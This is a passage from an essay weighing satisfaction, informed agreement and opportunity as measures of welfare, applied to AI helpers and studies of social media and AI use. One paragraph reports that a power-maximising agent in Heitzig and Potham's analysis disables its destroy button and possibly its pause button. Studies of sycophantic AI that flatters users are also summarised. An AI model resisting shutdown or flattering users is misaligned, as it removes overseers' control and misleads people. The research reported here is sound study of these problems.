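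Thoma uses this view to defend Bernheim and Rangel's method, which leaves the piano and the series unranked. Dana's morning and evening choices both reflect acceptable ways of weighing what she wants, so the gap in the ranking comes from her desires and not from a hidden mistake. The method does rank the piano above her tax return, which Sugden's criterion doesn't. Thoma points out that Sugden's criterion has gaps too.

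Sugden replies that the desires may be as unstable as the choices. Whatever Dana is thinking about will seem more important than it is, so on a lonely evening she may care mostly about company, and on the eve of a lesson mostly about practice. This is a good objection to using her desires to decide between the piano and the series, but Thoma doesn't use them that way. It would matter for the tax return only if Dana preferred to do that on some evenings.

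Sugden also doubts that economists can tell which choices are mistakes. In an experiment by Bernheim and others, people valued the same investment under two descriptions. One gave the final payout (say, $200 in ten years for $100 now), and the other gave the rate of return (say, $100 growing at about 7.2% a year). When a person didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated her valuation of the payout as the correct one. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. He is right that each can be worked out from the other, but people spend payouts, not rates of return, and someone who can't convert 7.2% a year into $200 is missing something she would probably want to know.

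Thoma questions why the approach lets an economist overrule people's choice of means while deferring to their ends. If the economist defers out of respect for people's judgement, even when people are wrong about what is good for them, it is unclear why that respect should not extend to their choice of means.

Fumagalli's comparison also favors preferences, with qualifications. He accepts that reconstructing what people would prefer if they were well informed is difficult and involves value judgements. But judging how much opportunity people have, and what it is worth to them, involves value judgements too. He adds that many people who know their preferences are unstable don't value the chance to act on them for its own sake, and that extra options can leave everyone worse off. For example, two people who can only cooperate both do well, but if each can also cheat, and gains by cheating whatever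 the other does, both may cheat and end up with less. This doesn't contradict Sugden's book, because his argument that more is better concerns adding to one person's options, not to everyone's at once.

Fumagalli argues persuasively that opportunity can't replace preferences as a general measure of welfare, but does less to show that a helper should rely on preferences when they don't settle a choice. Keeping both the piano and the series available to Dana has a clear advantage over picking one for her, even if opportunity is only part of her welfare.

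### Measuring people's power to reach their goals

Some AI researchers have turned a related idea into a number. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI agent should aim to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent forms no beliefs about which goals a person actually has, because preferences change and are hard to infer. For each goal g that she might have, it estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power, in bits, is

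W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment. If Dana can be sure of whichever of four activities she wants, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she would have only a 50% chance of each, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits.

Unlike Sugden's criterion, this formula ranks every pair of menus. When all the options are certain, it counts them, so it has the usual problem that the result depends on what counts as a separate option. The 200 episodes are worth 7.6 bits if each is a separate goal and zero bits if watching the series is a single goal. Someone has to draw up the list of goals, and the agent's measure of power depends on how they do it.

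The formula also penalises large menus, because Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options. Suppose Dana is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. With six options, she gets what she wants 7 times in 12, and her power is 1.03 bits. With 24 options, she gets it 7 times in 30, and her power is 0.39 bits. Six is the best number to offer for these invented odds. Sugden's criterion ranks the menu of 24 higher, provided it includes the original six options and something else she might want.

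The agent would depart furthest from Sugden when it looks ahead, because it counts future power as well as present power. It would therefore give someone the means to harm themselves only if it expected them not to use it. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of simple cases, an agent with a pause button and a destroy button usually leaves only the pause button working, since being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it considers itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this behavior is a fault. Sugden's responsible person would surely want both buttons to work and to decide when to press them.

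Less alarmingly, the agent sometimes checks an instruction before obeying it. In one small model, where the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, it checks twice. Heitzig and Potham also trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated human from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the human wanted to go. Opening the door gave the human new places to reach and removed none, so it is also an improvement by Sugden's criterion. The experiment shows that a machine can learn to widen someone's options, but it doesn't test cases where the two standards conflict.

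In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measure how AI assistants behave, not what users are able to do. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting in one's environment, and test six behaviors they think support it: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. For each behavior, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another graded the assistants' replies by deducting points from ten.

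In the tests of deferring, the user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. The 25 assistants, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39% on average, with Anthropic's models at 60% and xAI's at 18%. The assistants typically expressed some hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

An assistant can score high here while reducing the user's opportunity. A user can ignore a recommendation, but one who wants a recommendation and can't get it has lost an option. The tests of social boundaries raise the same problem, because an assistant loses points for agreeing to be someone's companion. The tests of value manipulation are closer to Sugden's view. In these, the user would give up money for something odd, such as palindromes, that they care about, and the assistant loses points for steering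 them back towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on these tests, at 25%.

Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a target, and their check on the grading suggests why. They had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. People evidently differ a lot over whether a given reply supports a user's agency, and a test of single replies can't show whether the user ended up with more options.

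## What studies find when they use more than one criterion

A strategy will usually do well by its own criterion, so the useful scores in Dana's table were the ones based on other criteria, such as the satisfaction score for asking. Those scores were invented, but in a few recent studies researchers recorded real scores on more than one kind of success for the same kind of help.

Like the table, such a study can show how much people lose on one criterion by gaining on another, but it can't show which criterion is right, however many people take part. Researchers also rarely measure the three criteria directly. They count thumbs-up ratings and ask people what they intend to do, so two criteria may seem to conflict when only these rough measures do.

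### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's judgement. They distinguish three risks: the user may come away with false beliefs, adopt Claude's value judgements in place of their own, or let Claude decide or write something that should express what the user cares about. In a typical example of the third, someone asks Claude what to text a romantic interest and sends the answer word for word. A language model graded each risk on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is fairly loose agreement on such a short scale.

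Severe risks were rare in 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, reported that the model flagged a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

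The approval figures come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was well below average for distorted actions and value judgements, but still above average for false beliefs.

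The low ratings are less informative because regret is one of the signs the model uses to pick out cases. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote. Eighty are happy with the result and never mention it again, and 20 come back to say it was a mistake. The model will pick out the 20, whose ratings will be low even though the message worked out well for most people. The figures also compare different conversations, so they don't show one person's opinion changing over time.

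Among the cases of false belief, Anthropic describes users who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and seem to have ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Most kept believing the theories. A thumbs-up from one of these users may be sincere, but it isn't informed agreement, because it depends on the user not knowing the facts. If the grading model was right about the facts, the ratings conflict with informed agreement, and a company that counted only ratings would not notice.

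A rating given on the spot is probably closer to satisfaction than to informed agreement, although the user is rating the answer rather than reporting how they feel. Regret is closer to informed agreement, because the user has seen how things turned out. Neither measures opportunity. Sharma and colleagues judge what happens to users rather than what users are able to do, so someone who could have written her own message but didn't may still count as disempowered. They also accept that the high ratings may reflect a real desire to defer to someone else, and some people might endorse that desire on reflection.

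Training an assistant to win approval doesn't necessarily make it riskier. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. For each conversation, they generated 32 replies and selected the best using a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters during training. Selecting replies this way barely changed the rate of harmful ones.

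### Getting the partner one chose

Unlike ratings from ordinary use, two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) show what people would have thought of different help. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Each person was then randomly assigned to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The main analysis covers 944 people, of whom 616 had chosen the AI.

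Among the people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied with the conversation than those who got a human. They also enjoyed it more, found their partner more empathetic and were keener to continue. Among the people who had chosen a human, which partner they got made no significant difference to those other three ratings. But those who got the AI were still 0.52 points more satisfied, an exception to the paper's title. This difference was significant only when Shi and colleagues combined the two experiments.

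These figures test deferring to choice, with satisfaction as the criterion. Honouring everyone's choice would have raised average satisfaction by about 0.80 points compared with giving everyone a human. Giving everyone the AI would have raised it by a further 0.18 points, because the people who wanted a human were slightly more satisfied with the AI. However, the human partners were strangers, and someone who wants to talk to a person usually has a friend in mind.

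The experiments don't show that having a choice makes a conversation better. Shi and colleagues randomised which partner people got but not which one they preferred, and people who chose the AI already thought it much less judgemental than a human. A language model's empathy scores for the AI's replies showed no difference between people who had wanted the AI and people who hadn't. Similarly, on evenings when Dana chooses the piano, she might enjoy it because she was in the mood for it, not because she was free to choose.

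After the chat, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose it next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that past experience shapes later choices, and they stress the pull towards AI. But most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it less uncomfortable than they had feared. In the group assigned to a human, the share choosing the AI fell from 62% before the chat to 45.5% after it. The group assigned to the AI hardly changed overall, since 68% had already chosen it before the chat. Because everyone had a conversation, it is hard to know how much people's answers would have changed without one.

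A 28-day study with OpenAI gives better evidence that using AI can shift people's preferences towards it. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. In the personal group, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Participants answered the two questions separately, so they could say yes to both. Preferences in the non-personal group hardly changed.

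This change could be good or bad by the standard of informed agreement. People may have learned that an AI is more supportive than they thought, which would make their later preference better informed. Or the conversations may have given them a taste for AI company that their earlier selves would have rejected. The figures fit both explanations. People who come to prefer an AI still have the opportunity to call a friend, unless the friend drifts away. Shi and colleagues recorded only what people said they would choose, so it is unclear whether anyone saw less of their friends.

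### Flattery

Most people seem to like an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three versions of the same language model. One affirmed whatever the user thought, one was neutral, and one challenged the user. The versions were unlabeled, and each conversation lasted three turns. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

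A separate experiment with 1,364 people measured the effects of flattery over time. Those who used an AI had 12 conversations with one of the three versions over three weeks, mostly about questionable plans or habits, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the flattering one felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

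The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and comes from a measure that the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance. They found no change in the time people spent with others. Social satisfaction may have dropped because people compared their friends with the AI. People felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral version and 0.13 points with the flattering one. This narrowing of the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction.

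Two measures of satisfaction conflict here, because the conversations went better but the rest of people's social lives seemed worse to them. Someone who adds up feelings hour by hour would give more weight to the social life, because it takes up far more of the week than 12 short chats. However, the 5.51 is a judgement people made looking back, not a record of how each hour felt, and the flattering version made no difference to their general emotional well-being. The relationship-seeking models in the trials by Kirk and colleagues were also engaging but had no measurable benefit to health. So a hedonist has a reason to be suspicious of flattery, but no clear evidence that it makes people feel worse overall.

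The 54.6% also doesn't measure informed agreement, because those people had spent only a few minutes with the AI and nobody had told them what three weeks of it might do. They also weren't the people whose social satisfaction fell, so the people who like flattery most may be the ones it affects least. To measure informed agreement, someone would have to explain the results, probably including that the flattering version's advice was also more self-focused, and ask people again. Many might reasonably stick with their choice, since social satisfaction dropped by only 0.19 points.

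### When choosing has its own costs

Shi and colleagues asked people what they wanted and then gave some of them the opposite. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) examines whether people would sometimes be better off getting something without having to choose it. In its example, Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it but would feel too guilty to take it, so she always divides it equally. If she could hand the decision to someone certain to give her everything, she would feel responsible for that too, and would refuse. Her choices therefore never show that she would be happiest if someone simply gave her all the money.

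The problem is easy to state in symbols. Let U(X, x) be how well off a person is when she picks option x from the set X. Now suppose that having the set X in front of her also affects her by some amount W(X), whatever she picks. Her total is

U(X, x) + W(X).

Since W(X) is the same for every option in the set, it can't affect which one she picks. Dana would make the same choices whether being left to decide made her two points better off or two points worse off. Someone who only watches her choose therefore can't tell whether having the choice makes her better off.

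To get around this, Bernheim and colleagues combined choices with ratings. In the main part of their experiment, either the participant or a computer decided how to divide a small sum of money between the participant and a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for the participant and nothing for the partner. The 2,365 participants rated seven feelings about each outcome, including guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers used people's own decisions to estimate the weight they gave each feeling, applied the same weights to the computer's decisions, and converted the results into dollars.

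People were better off when the computer decided. On average, the same division was worth $1.03 more to them if it was one of the less equal ones and $0.37 more if it was one of the more equal ones. When the computer also showed them the option it had rejected, the less equal divisions were still worth $0.76 more, but the advantage for the more equal ones was no longer significant. Adding options could also make the existing ones feel worse. When people could take a payment and leave without their partner ever knowing, choosing the more equal division was worth $0.42 less to them than in the same game without the exit. The exit is an improvement by Sugden's criterion, provided someone might want it, even though it made an existing option worse by people's own weighted feelings.

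Bernheim and colleagues also argue that happiness and satisfaction ratings aren't enough to measure welfare. Even among people who expected the same happiness and satisfaction from an option, those who expected less guilt were more likely to choose it. People were 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option if they gave it the highest guilt rating rather than the lowest, and 28 points more likely if they gave it the highest rating for financial satisfaction rather than the lowest.

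This shows that people don't choose only by happiness and satisfaction. It doesn't show that ratings of happiness and satisfaction mismeasure welfare unless welfare means having the feelings one wants, as Bernheim and colleagues assume, and choices reveal which feelings people want. A hedonist could accept all the numbers and conclude that people sometimes give up happiness to avoid guilt.

In surveys from 2025, the same researchers found cases where people would rather decide for themselves. They asked almost 500 people about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on a retirement plan from 10% to 30% to help people control themselves. If they could choose the higher penalty, 44.0% said it would make them better off, compared with only 19.3% if the government imposed it. People also expected to feel much more anger and irritation if it was imposed. The question was hypothetical, and people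 may dislike governments more than they would dislike a helper. But the result suggests that Dana could welcome a lock on her television that she had asked for and resent the same lock if her helper had installed it unasked. Counting what she can do on Wednesday evening would not distinguish between the two locks.

### Leaving social media

In the money game, people were better off without a decision they had to make. Social media may be an option that people keep using but would be better off without. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this in two randomised experiments before the 2020 US election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Some participants deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the last six weeks of the campaign, while a control group did so for only the first of those weeks. According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000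 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025), the researchers say the experiments were 20 times larger than any before them.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Satisfaction and opportunity conflict here, since people felt slightly better with one option fewer, but the gain is so small that someone who values the option could easily decide to keep it. The effect might also differ outside an election campaign or in other countries. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, December 2025) sets out plans for a worldwide field experiment, following pilots with 894 people in three countries.

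How much people value social media platforms depends on the question they are asked. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein's chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026), reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up, much as people valued the coffee mugs more once they owned them. But many users also wish the platform they use didn't exist, and would even pay to get rid of it. Sunstein attributes this to many people using social media because others do. Someone who leaves alone misses her friends' posts, which wouldn't happen if everyone left.

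If this is right, a user can refuse to leave the platform and vote to abolish it without contradicting herself. If a helper asks her "Do you want to keep your account?", she will say yes, and her answer will be honest and reasonably well informed, but it won't show that she is glad the platform exists. Sugden's argument for more options doesn't settle that either, because the platform is open to everyone at once.

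### Feeds that people would choose for themselves

Most people stay on social media, so how a platform ranks what they see also matters. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults curated for themselves with the feed that would get the most engagement. The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did. If the participants' wishes had been unrelated to engagement, the curated and random feeds should have resembled it about equally. The participants seem to have moved down some of what an engagement ranking moves up. They did not shut out opposing political views, which appeared in their feeds at a similar rate.

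This is a conflict between what people ask for and what holds their attention. It is also a conflict between informed agreement and satisfaction only if engagement reflects enjoyment, and return visits can be a poor measure of enjoyment. It is equally possible that the participants would have found their own feeds worthy and dull after a week.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the finished feeds. One group was first interviewed about what they wanted; 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Another group stated their wishes by a structured manual method and was almost evenly split, with 33% preferring the new feed, 28% the baseline and 37% neutral. Asking seems to work better when it is more like a conversation, but the experiment didn't test this directly, because each group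 compared its new feed only with the baseline, and a clear result in just one group doesn't establish a difference between the two.

The design also leaves open whether people liked the ranking or just the posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers take posts from a user's "For You" timeline on Twitter, order them once by the values the user reports in a survey and once by Twitter's engagement ranking, and show the top twenty of each side by side. Because Twitter has already picked all the posts to interest that user, any preference between the feeds more likely reflects the ranking. But a post Twitter never picked can't appear in either feed, even if it is exactly what the user would have asked for.

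### Where the criteria agreed

None of these researchers counted the options people had, so the opportunity entries in the table below are based on what people became able or unable to choose. "Not measured" means that the study contains no measure close to the criterion.

| Study | Informed agreement | Satisfaction | Opportunity | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Some users regret acting on Claude's help; others approve because of false beliefs | Risky conversations get better ratings than average | Not measured | Conflict |
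| Shi and colleagues | Later preferences shift, perhaps through learning | Higher with the AI, especially for people who chose it | Researchers honoured or overrode each choice at random | Agreement for people who chose the AI, slight conflict for the rest |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 54.6% choose flattery without knowing its effects | Better conversations, less satisfying social life | Not measured | Two measures of satisfaction conflict |
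| Bernheim and colleagues, money game | Not measured | Weighted feelings are better when a computer decides | Wider when people decide | Conflict |
| Bernheim and colleagues, retirement survey | 44.0% expect to be better off if they choose the penalty, 19.3% if the government imposes it | People expect less anger if they choose it | Wider when people decide | Agreement |
| Allcott and colleagues | Not measured | Slightly higher after leaving | Narrower after leaving | Small conflict |
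| Sunstein | Many would pay to abolish a platform they use | Not measured | Narrower if the platform goes | Conflict |
| *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* | People's own feeds differ sharply from the engagement feed | Engagement only, a weak sign of enjoyment | Not measured | Possible conflict |
| *Social Media Feed Elicitation* | 48% prefer the interview-based feed, 29% the baseline | Not measured | Not measured | Only one criterion measured |

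## Whether a higher standard can choose among the criteria

When the criteria conflict, as they did in several of these studies, more data won't show which one to follow, but a more general principle might. One could propose axioms that any account of a person's good must satisfy, ask which criterion people would accept as a rule for dealing with one another, or start from particular cases where the right answer seems clear.

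### Four axioms

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev state four axioms about how a person's choices relate to what is better for them. Suppose for now that morning and evening are only contexts for Dana, meaning that the hour affects what she chooses but not how good the options are. For any two options x and y, the axioms are:

- Normative individualism: x can be better than y for Dana only if she chooses x over y in at least one context, and if she chooses x over y in every context, x is better for her.
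- Choice context-independence: Dana makes the same choices in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for Dana is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever Dana chooses is better for her in that context.

Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, and the rest are value judgements. If individualism and choice context-independence hold, the other two axioms follow:

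1. Suppose Dana chooses the piano over the series in one context. Her choices don't vary, so she chooses it in every context, and by individualism the piano is better for her.
2. Now suppose the piano is better for her. By individualism she chooses it in at least one context, and since her choices don't vary, she chooses it in all of them.
3. So in every context, what she chooses and what is better for her are the same, which is consumer sovereignty.
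4. Her choices are the same in every context, so what is better for her is too, which is normative context-independence.

As long as economists assumed that choices didn't vary with context, they didn't need to decide which of the value judgements they were relying on. But Dana chooses the piano in the morning and the series in the evening. Consumer sovereignty implies that each option is better for her at the time she chooses it. Normative context-independence implies that one of them must be better for her at both times. These can't both be right, and individualism doesn't settle which is, because Dana chooses each option at least once.

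Even together, the four axioms don't guarantee a utility function. If Dana made her three circular choices at every hour of the day, the axioms could all hold, and the ranking of what is better for her would be circular in the same way. Standard welfare economics avoids this by separately assuming that choices are transitive.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the axioms to classify the main approaches in welfare economics. They call the approach of Thaler, Sunstein and others "behavioural paternalism". Its standard is the preferences people would have without their biases.

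| Approach | Closest criterion | Normative individualism | Choice context-independence | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural paternalism | Informed agreement | Kept | Rejected | Kept | Rejected |
| Opportunity | Opportunity | Kept | Rejected | Rejected | Kept |
| Experienced utility | Satisfaction | Rejected | Rejected | Kept | Rejected |

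They say Bernheim and Rangel's method has all four, but it gets them by setting aside the choices that vary, which are the ones Dana needs help with.

Some of these entries are debatable. Sugden ranks menus and never claims that the series is better for Dana in the evening, so consumer sovereignty is at best a translation of his view. The published version of the article, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, changes two entries. Behavioural paternalism loses individualism, because an economist who insists on consistency may be imposing a standard that the person doesn't share. Experienced utility loses normative context-independence, because someone might enjoy ice cream more than a doughnut in summer and less in winter. The second change seems wrong by the article's own definition of context, because a season that changes how much someone enjoys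 ice cream affects how good the ice cream is for them and so isn't mere context.

### Reasons for putting individualism first

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want individualism to be the basis of welfare analysis. This requirement excludes experienced utility before anyone has compared it with the alternatives, so their reasons matter a lot. They argue that experienced utility leaves the definition of a person's welfare entirely to the economist, and that this definition is arbitrary and ignores the person's agency. They quote Kahneman's view that policies which give people more good experiences are worth pursuing "even if people do not describe themselves as happier or more satisfied".

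Dana would have good reason to resent a helper that told her that her life was improving when she thought it wasn't. But this is mainly an objection to letting the helper decide, and hedonists can make it too. It doesn't show that enjoyment is the wrong thing to measure.

The axiom also assumes an answer to the disputed question. Suppose someone would choose the longer cold-water trial in every context. Individualism implies that the longer trial is better for her. A hedonist would say that she keeps choosing extra pain because her memory misleads her. Someone who doubts that choices are a good guide to welfare in such cases has no reason to accept the axiom.

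Read literally, individualism can even conflict with informed agreement. In an example from Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, a voter is considering a centrist politician called Smith, without knowing that Smith has a team artificially boosting his visibility on social media. If the voter picks Smith in every context, individualism implies that Smith is the better candidate for him, although he might be appalled to learn about the team. A defender of the axiom could sensibly reply that knowing the facts should count as one of the contexts, but this builds informed agreement into the axiom. The 2026 article makes a related change to consumer sovereignty, proposing a weaker version under which a choice is not automatically trusted if the person is unaware of irrelevant influences on it.

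More axioms might produce a single ranking for Dana. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest borrowing them from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one, and treating each context as if it were a voter. Suppose Dana has these rankings:

| Context | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Piano | Series | Friend |
| Evening | Series | Friend | Piano |
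| Saturday afternoon | Friend | Piano | Series |

The piano ranks above the series in two of the three contexts, the series ranks above phoning the friend in two, and phoning the friend ranks above the piano in two. Majority voting therefore reproduces Dana's original circle, even though each of the three rankings is consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have related problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings the voters have. Suppose it also respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how the voters rank those two. Then one voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. In Dana's case, the dictator would be a time of day, and someone would have to justify choosing the morning. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev cite research suggesting that it may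 be possible to combine one person's rankings only if they don't conflict much, but people whose rankings conflict so little need the least help.

### What people could agree on

Sugden's contractarianism suggests looking for a criterion that each person has reason to accept. In *What should economists do now?*, Sugden explains that a contractarian argument has to appeal to people's interests as they understand them, so only reasons that actual citizens accept count. The more the argument depends on a particular ethical view, the fewer people it can persuade.

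Sugden makes this point against the economist James Buchanan, whose contractarianism he otherwise follows. Buchanan wrote that people want liberty in order to become the people they want to become. Sugden objects that someone with no plans for self-improvement would then have no reason to want liberty. He says that over five years he had chosen coffee hundreds of times when Coke was available, and could not remember ever choosing Coke. He still wants Coke on the menu because he can imagine wanting it one day.

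Opportunity does well by this test. A hedonist can want a large menu because it probably has something enjoyable on it, and someone who values reflection can want it so that she can act on her conclusions. Informed agreement does less well as a public rule, because people must first accept that some of their choices are mistakes. They often do. Sugden thinks most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they might approve of a regulator who makes firms display the most important clauses. He is more doubtful about fuel-economy rules for cars. Sunstein defends these rules by arguing that buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs, but a contractarian can use that argument only if the buyers believe this about themselves.

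Choosing a criterion by what people would accept looks like informed agreement applied to criteria instead of evenings. People might still accept opportunity, as Sugden hopes, so this doesn't guarantee that informed agreement will be chosen. Sugden is looking for terms on which people can cooperate, not claiming that whatever they agree to is good for them. This limits what an agreement can show. Two people might settle on opportunity because neither trusts the other to judge what is good for them. Opportunity could be an excellent compromise even if a larger menu made neither of them better off, and someone who cares only about satisfaction could accept it without changing her mind about what makes an evening go well.

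The outcome also depends on who is agreeing. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Sunstein likes that this removes irrelevant influences, but Sugden thinks Rawls's imaginary choosers are too much like the inner rational agent. The way a theorist describes idealized people strongly influences what they will choose. If they are calm and reflective, for instance, they would probably favor informed agreement.

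Actual people may disagree with themselves. Sugden accepts that people can have different preferences as voters than as shoppers. In the small town with the new hypermarket, residents might vote to protect the traditional shops but still shop at the hypermarket. Sugden says he is addressing people as participants in markets, but he doesn't claim that their market preferences have more authority than their votes. The same residents might therefore choose one criterion at a town meeting and another while shopping.

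Dana might also switch criteria. When she plans her week on Sunday, she may think a good evening is one she will approve of later. On Wednesday night, when she is tired, she may think it is one that feels good. If someone then offers to lock her television, she may care most about keeping her options open. Sugden objects to ranking her evenings by her desires because these may be as unstable as her choices. The same objection applies equally to her agreement to his criterion.

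### A contract with oneself

Perhaps the agreement Dana needs is with herself. *The view from Manywhere* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) describes someone deciding whether to order a large dessert at lunch, which he would enjoy but would probably make him sleepy afterwards. His afternoon self can reasonably ask his lunchtime self not to ruin a productive afternoon, and his lunchtime self can reasonably ask not to have the meal spoiled. He should consider the choice from both positions and then take responsibility for it. Neither his current self nor an imaginary enlightened self always has the final say.

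Dana could compare her morning and evening points of view in the same way, and it might well help her decide. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev expect the result of such bargaining to depend on context too. They judge a situation by the influences the person is unaware of, not by the choice she makes. If M is the set of features that influence a choice and K is the set of features she knows about, then M \ K is the set of influences she is unaware of. One situation is better than another if its M \ K is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that she is unaware of fewer influences and none of them are new.

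By this standard, someone who knows why they smoke or overeat and is happy with the reasons is better placed than someone who lives healthily without knowing why. Anyone who judges by satisfaction could reasonably disagree, since the healthy person may feel much better. The standard therefore adds another column to Dana's table but gives her no way to choose among the existing ones.

### Preferences about preferences

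Dana might also have a view about which of her preferences should win. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preferences" for people's preferences about what their own preferences are or will be. For example, someone may notice racist instincts in herself and wish she didn't have them. If Dana wishes she still wanted to practise the piano when evening came, a helper has a reason to side with her morning self.

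This works only if Dana's meta-preference is strong enough. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Dana might mildly wish she were keener on the piano but badly want a rest. To weigh the two, she might appeal to a further preference, such as a desire to be consistent, but then she would have to decide how much that one should count.

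Asking what Dana would prefer with full information, plenty of time and no pressure doesn't settle which of her preferences count, because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reject a test that relies on calm reflection. Dana can't use the test to find out whether she is one of those people without already trusting one of her moods over the other.

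She may also have no relevant meta-preference. Oliver argues in *On choice inconsistency* that people who choose inconsistently may not regard either choice as an error. Sugden recalls going to university at 18, looking forward to new experiences and a good career. He says that if someone had told him he should also try to improve his preferences, he could have replied that it was up to him to decide whether they needed improving.

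Appealing to rationality doesn't supply the missing standard. Thoma allows that a perfectly rational person whose desires didn't settle a choice might pick one ranking arbitrarily and stick to it, so that nobody could exploit her with a money pump. But a helper couldn't work out which ranking a perfectly rational Dana would pick. Even if it could, following that ranking would treat the real Dana's wishes as more precise than they are.

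### Judging by cases

Particular cases might help if general principles don't. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people the happiest possible experiences while they were connected to it. In Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's summary, he gave three reasons for refusing to connect. People want to do things as well as experience doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and the machine would confine them to a man-made reality. If satisfaction is the only criterion, connecting Dana to the machine would be the best help anyone could give her, which many people find very hard to accept.

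The other criteria have different implications. Under the informed agreement criterion, the helper shouldn't connect Dana if she would refuse once she knew the facts. Under the opportunity criterion, offering her the machine would be an improvement, provided she might want it and could leave whenever she liked.

Hedonists can reply, as they do about Bernheim's holiday pill, that people care about things other than their own welfare. Philosophers have also considered the reverse case. Suppose Dana learns that she has been in the machine all her life and could leave for a real life she knows nothing about. If she would rather stay, her reluctance to enter the machine may have been partly attachment to the life she already had, much as the students valued a mug more once they owned it. But staying wouldn't show that she cares only about feelings, because leaving would mean losing everyone she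 thinks she knows.

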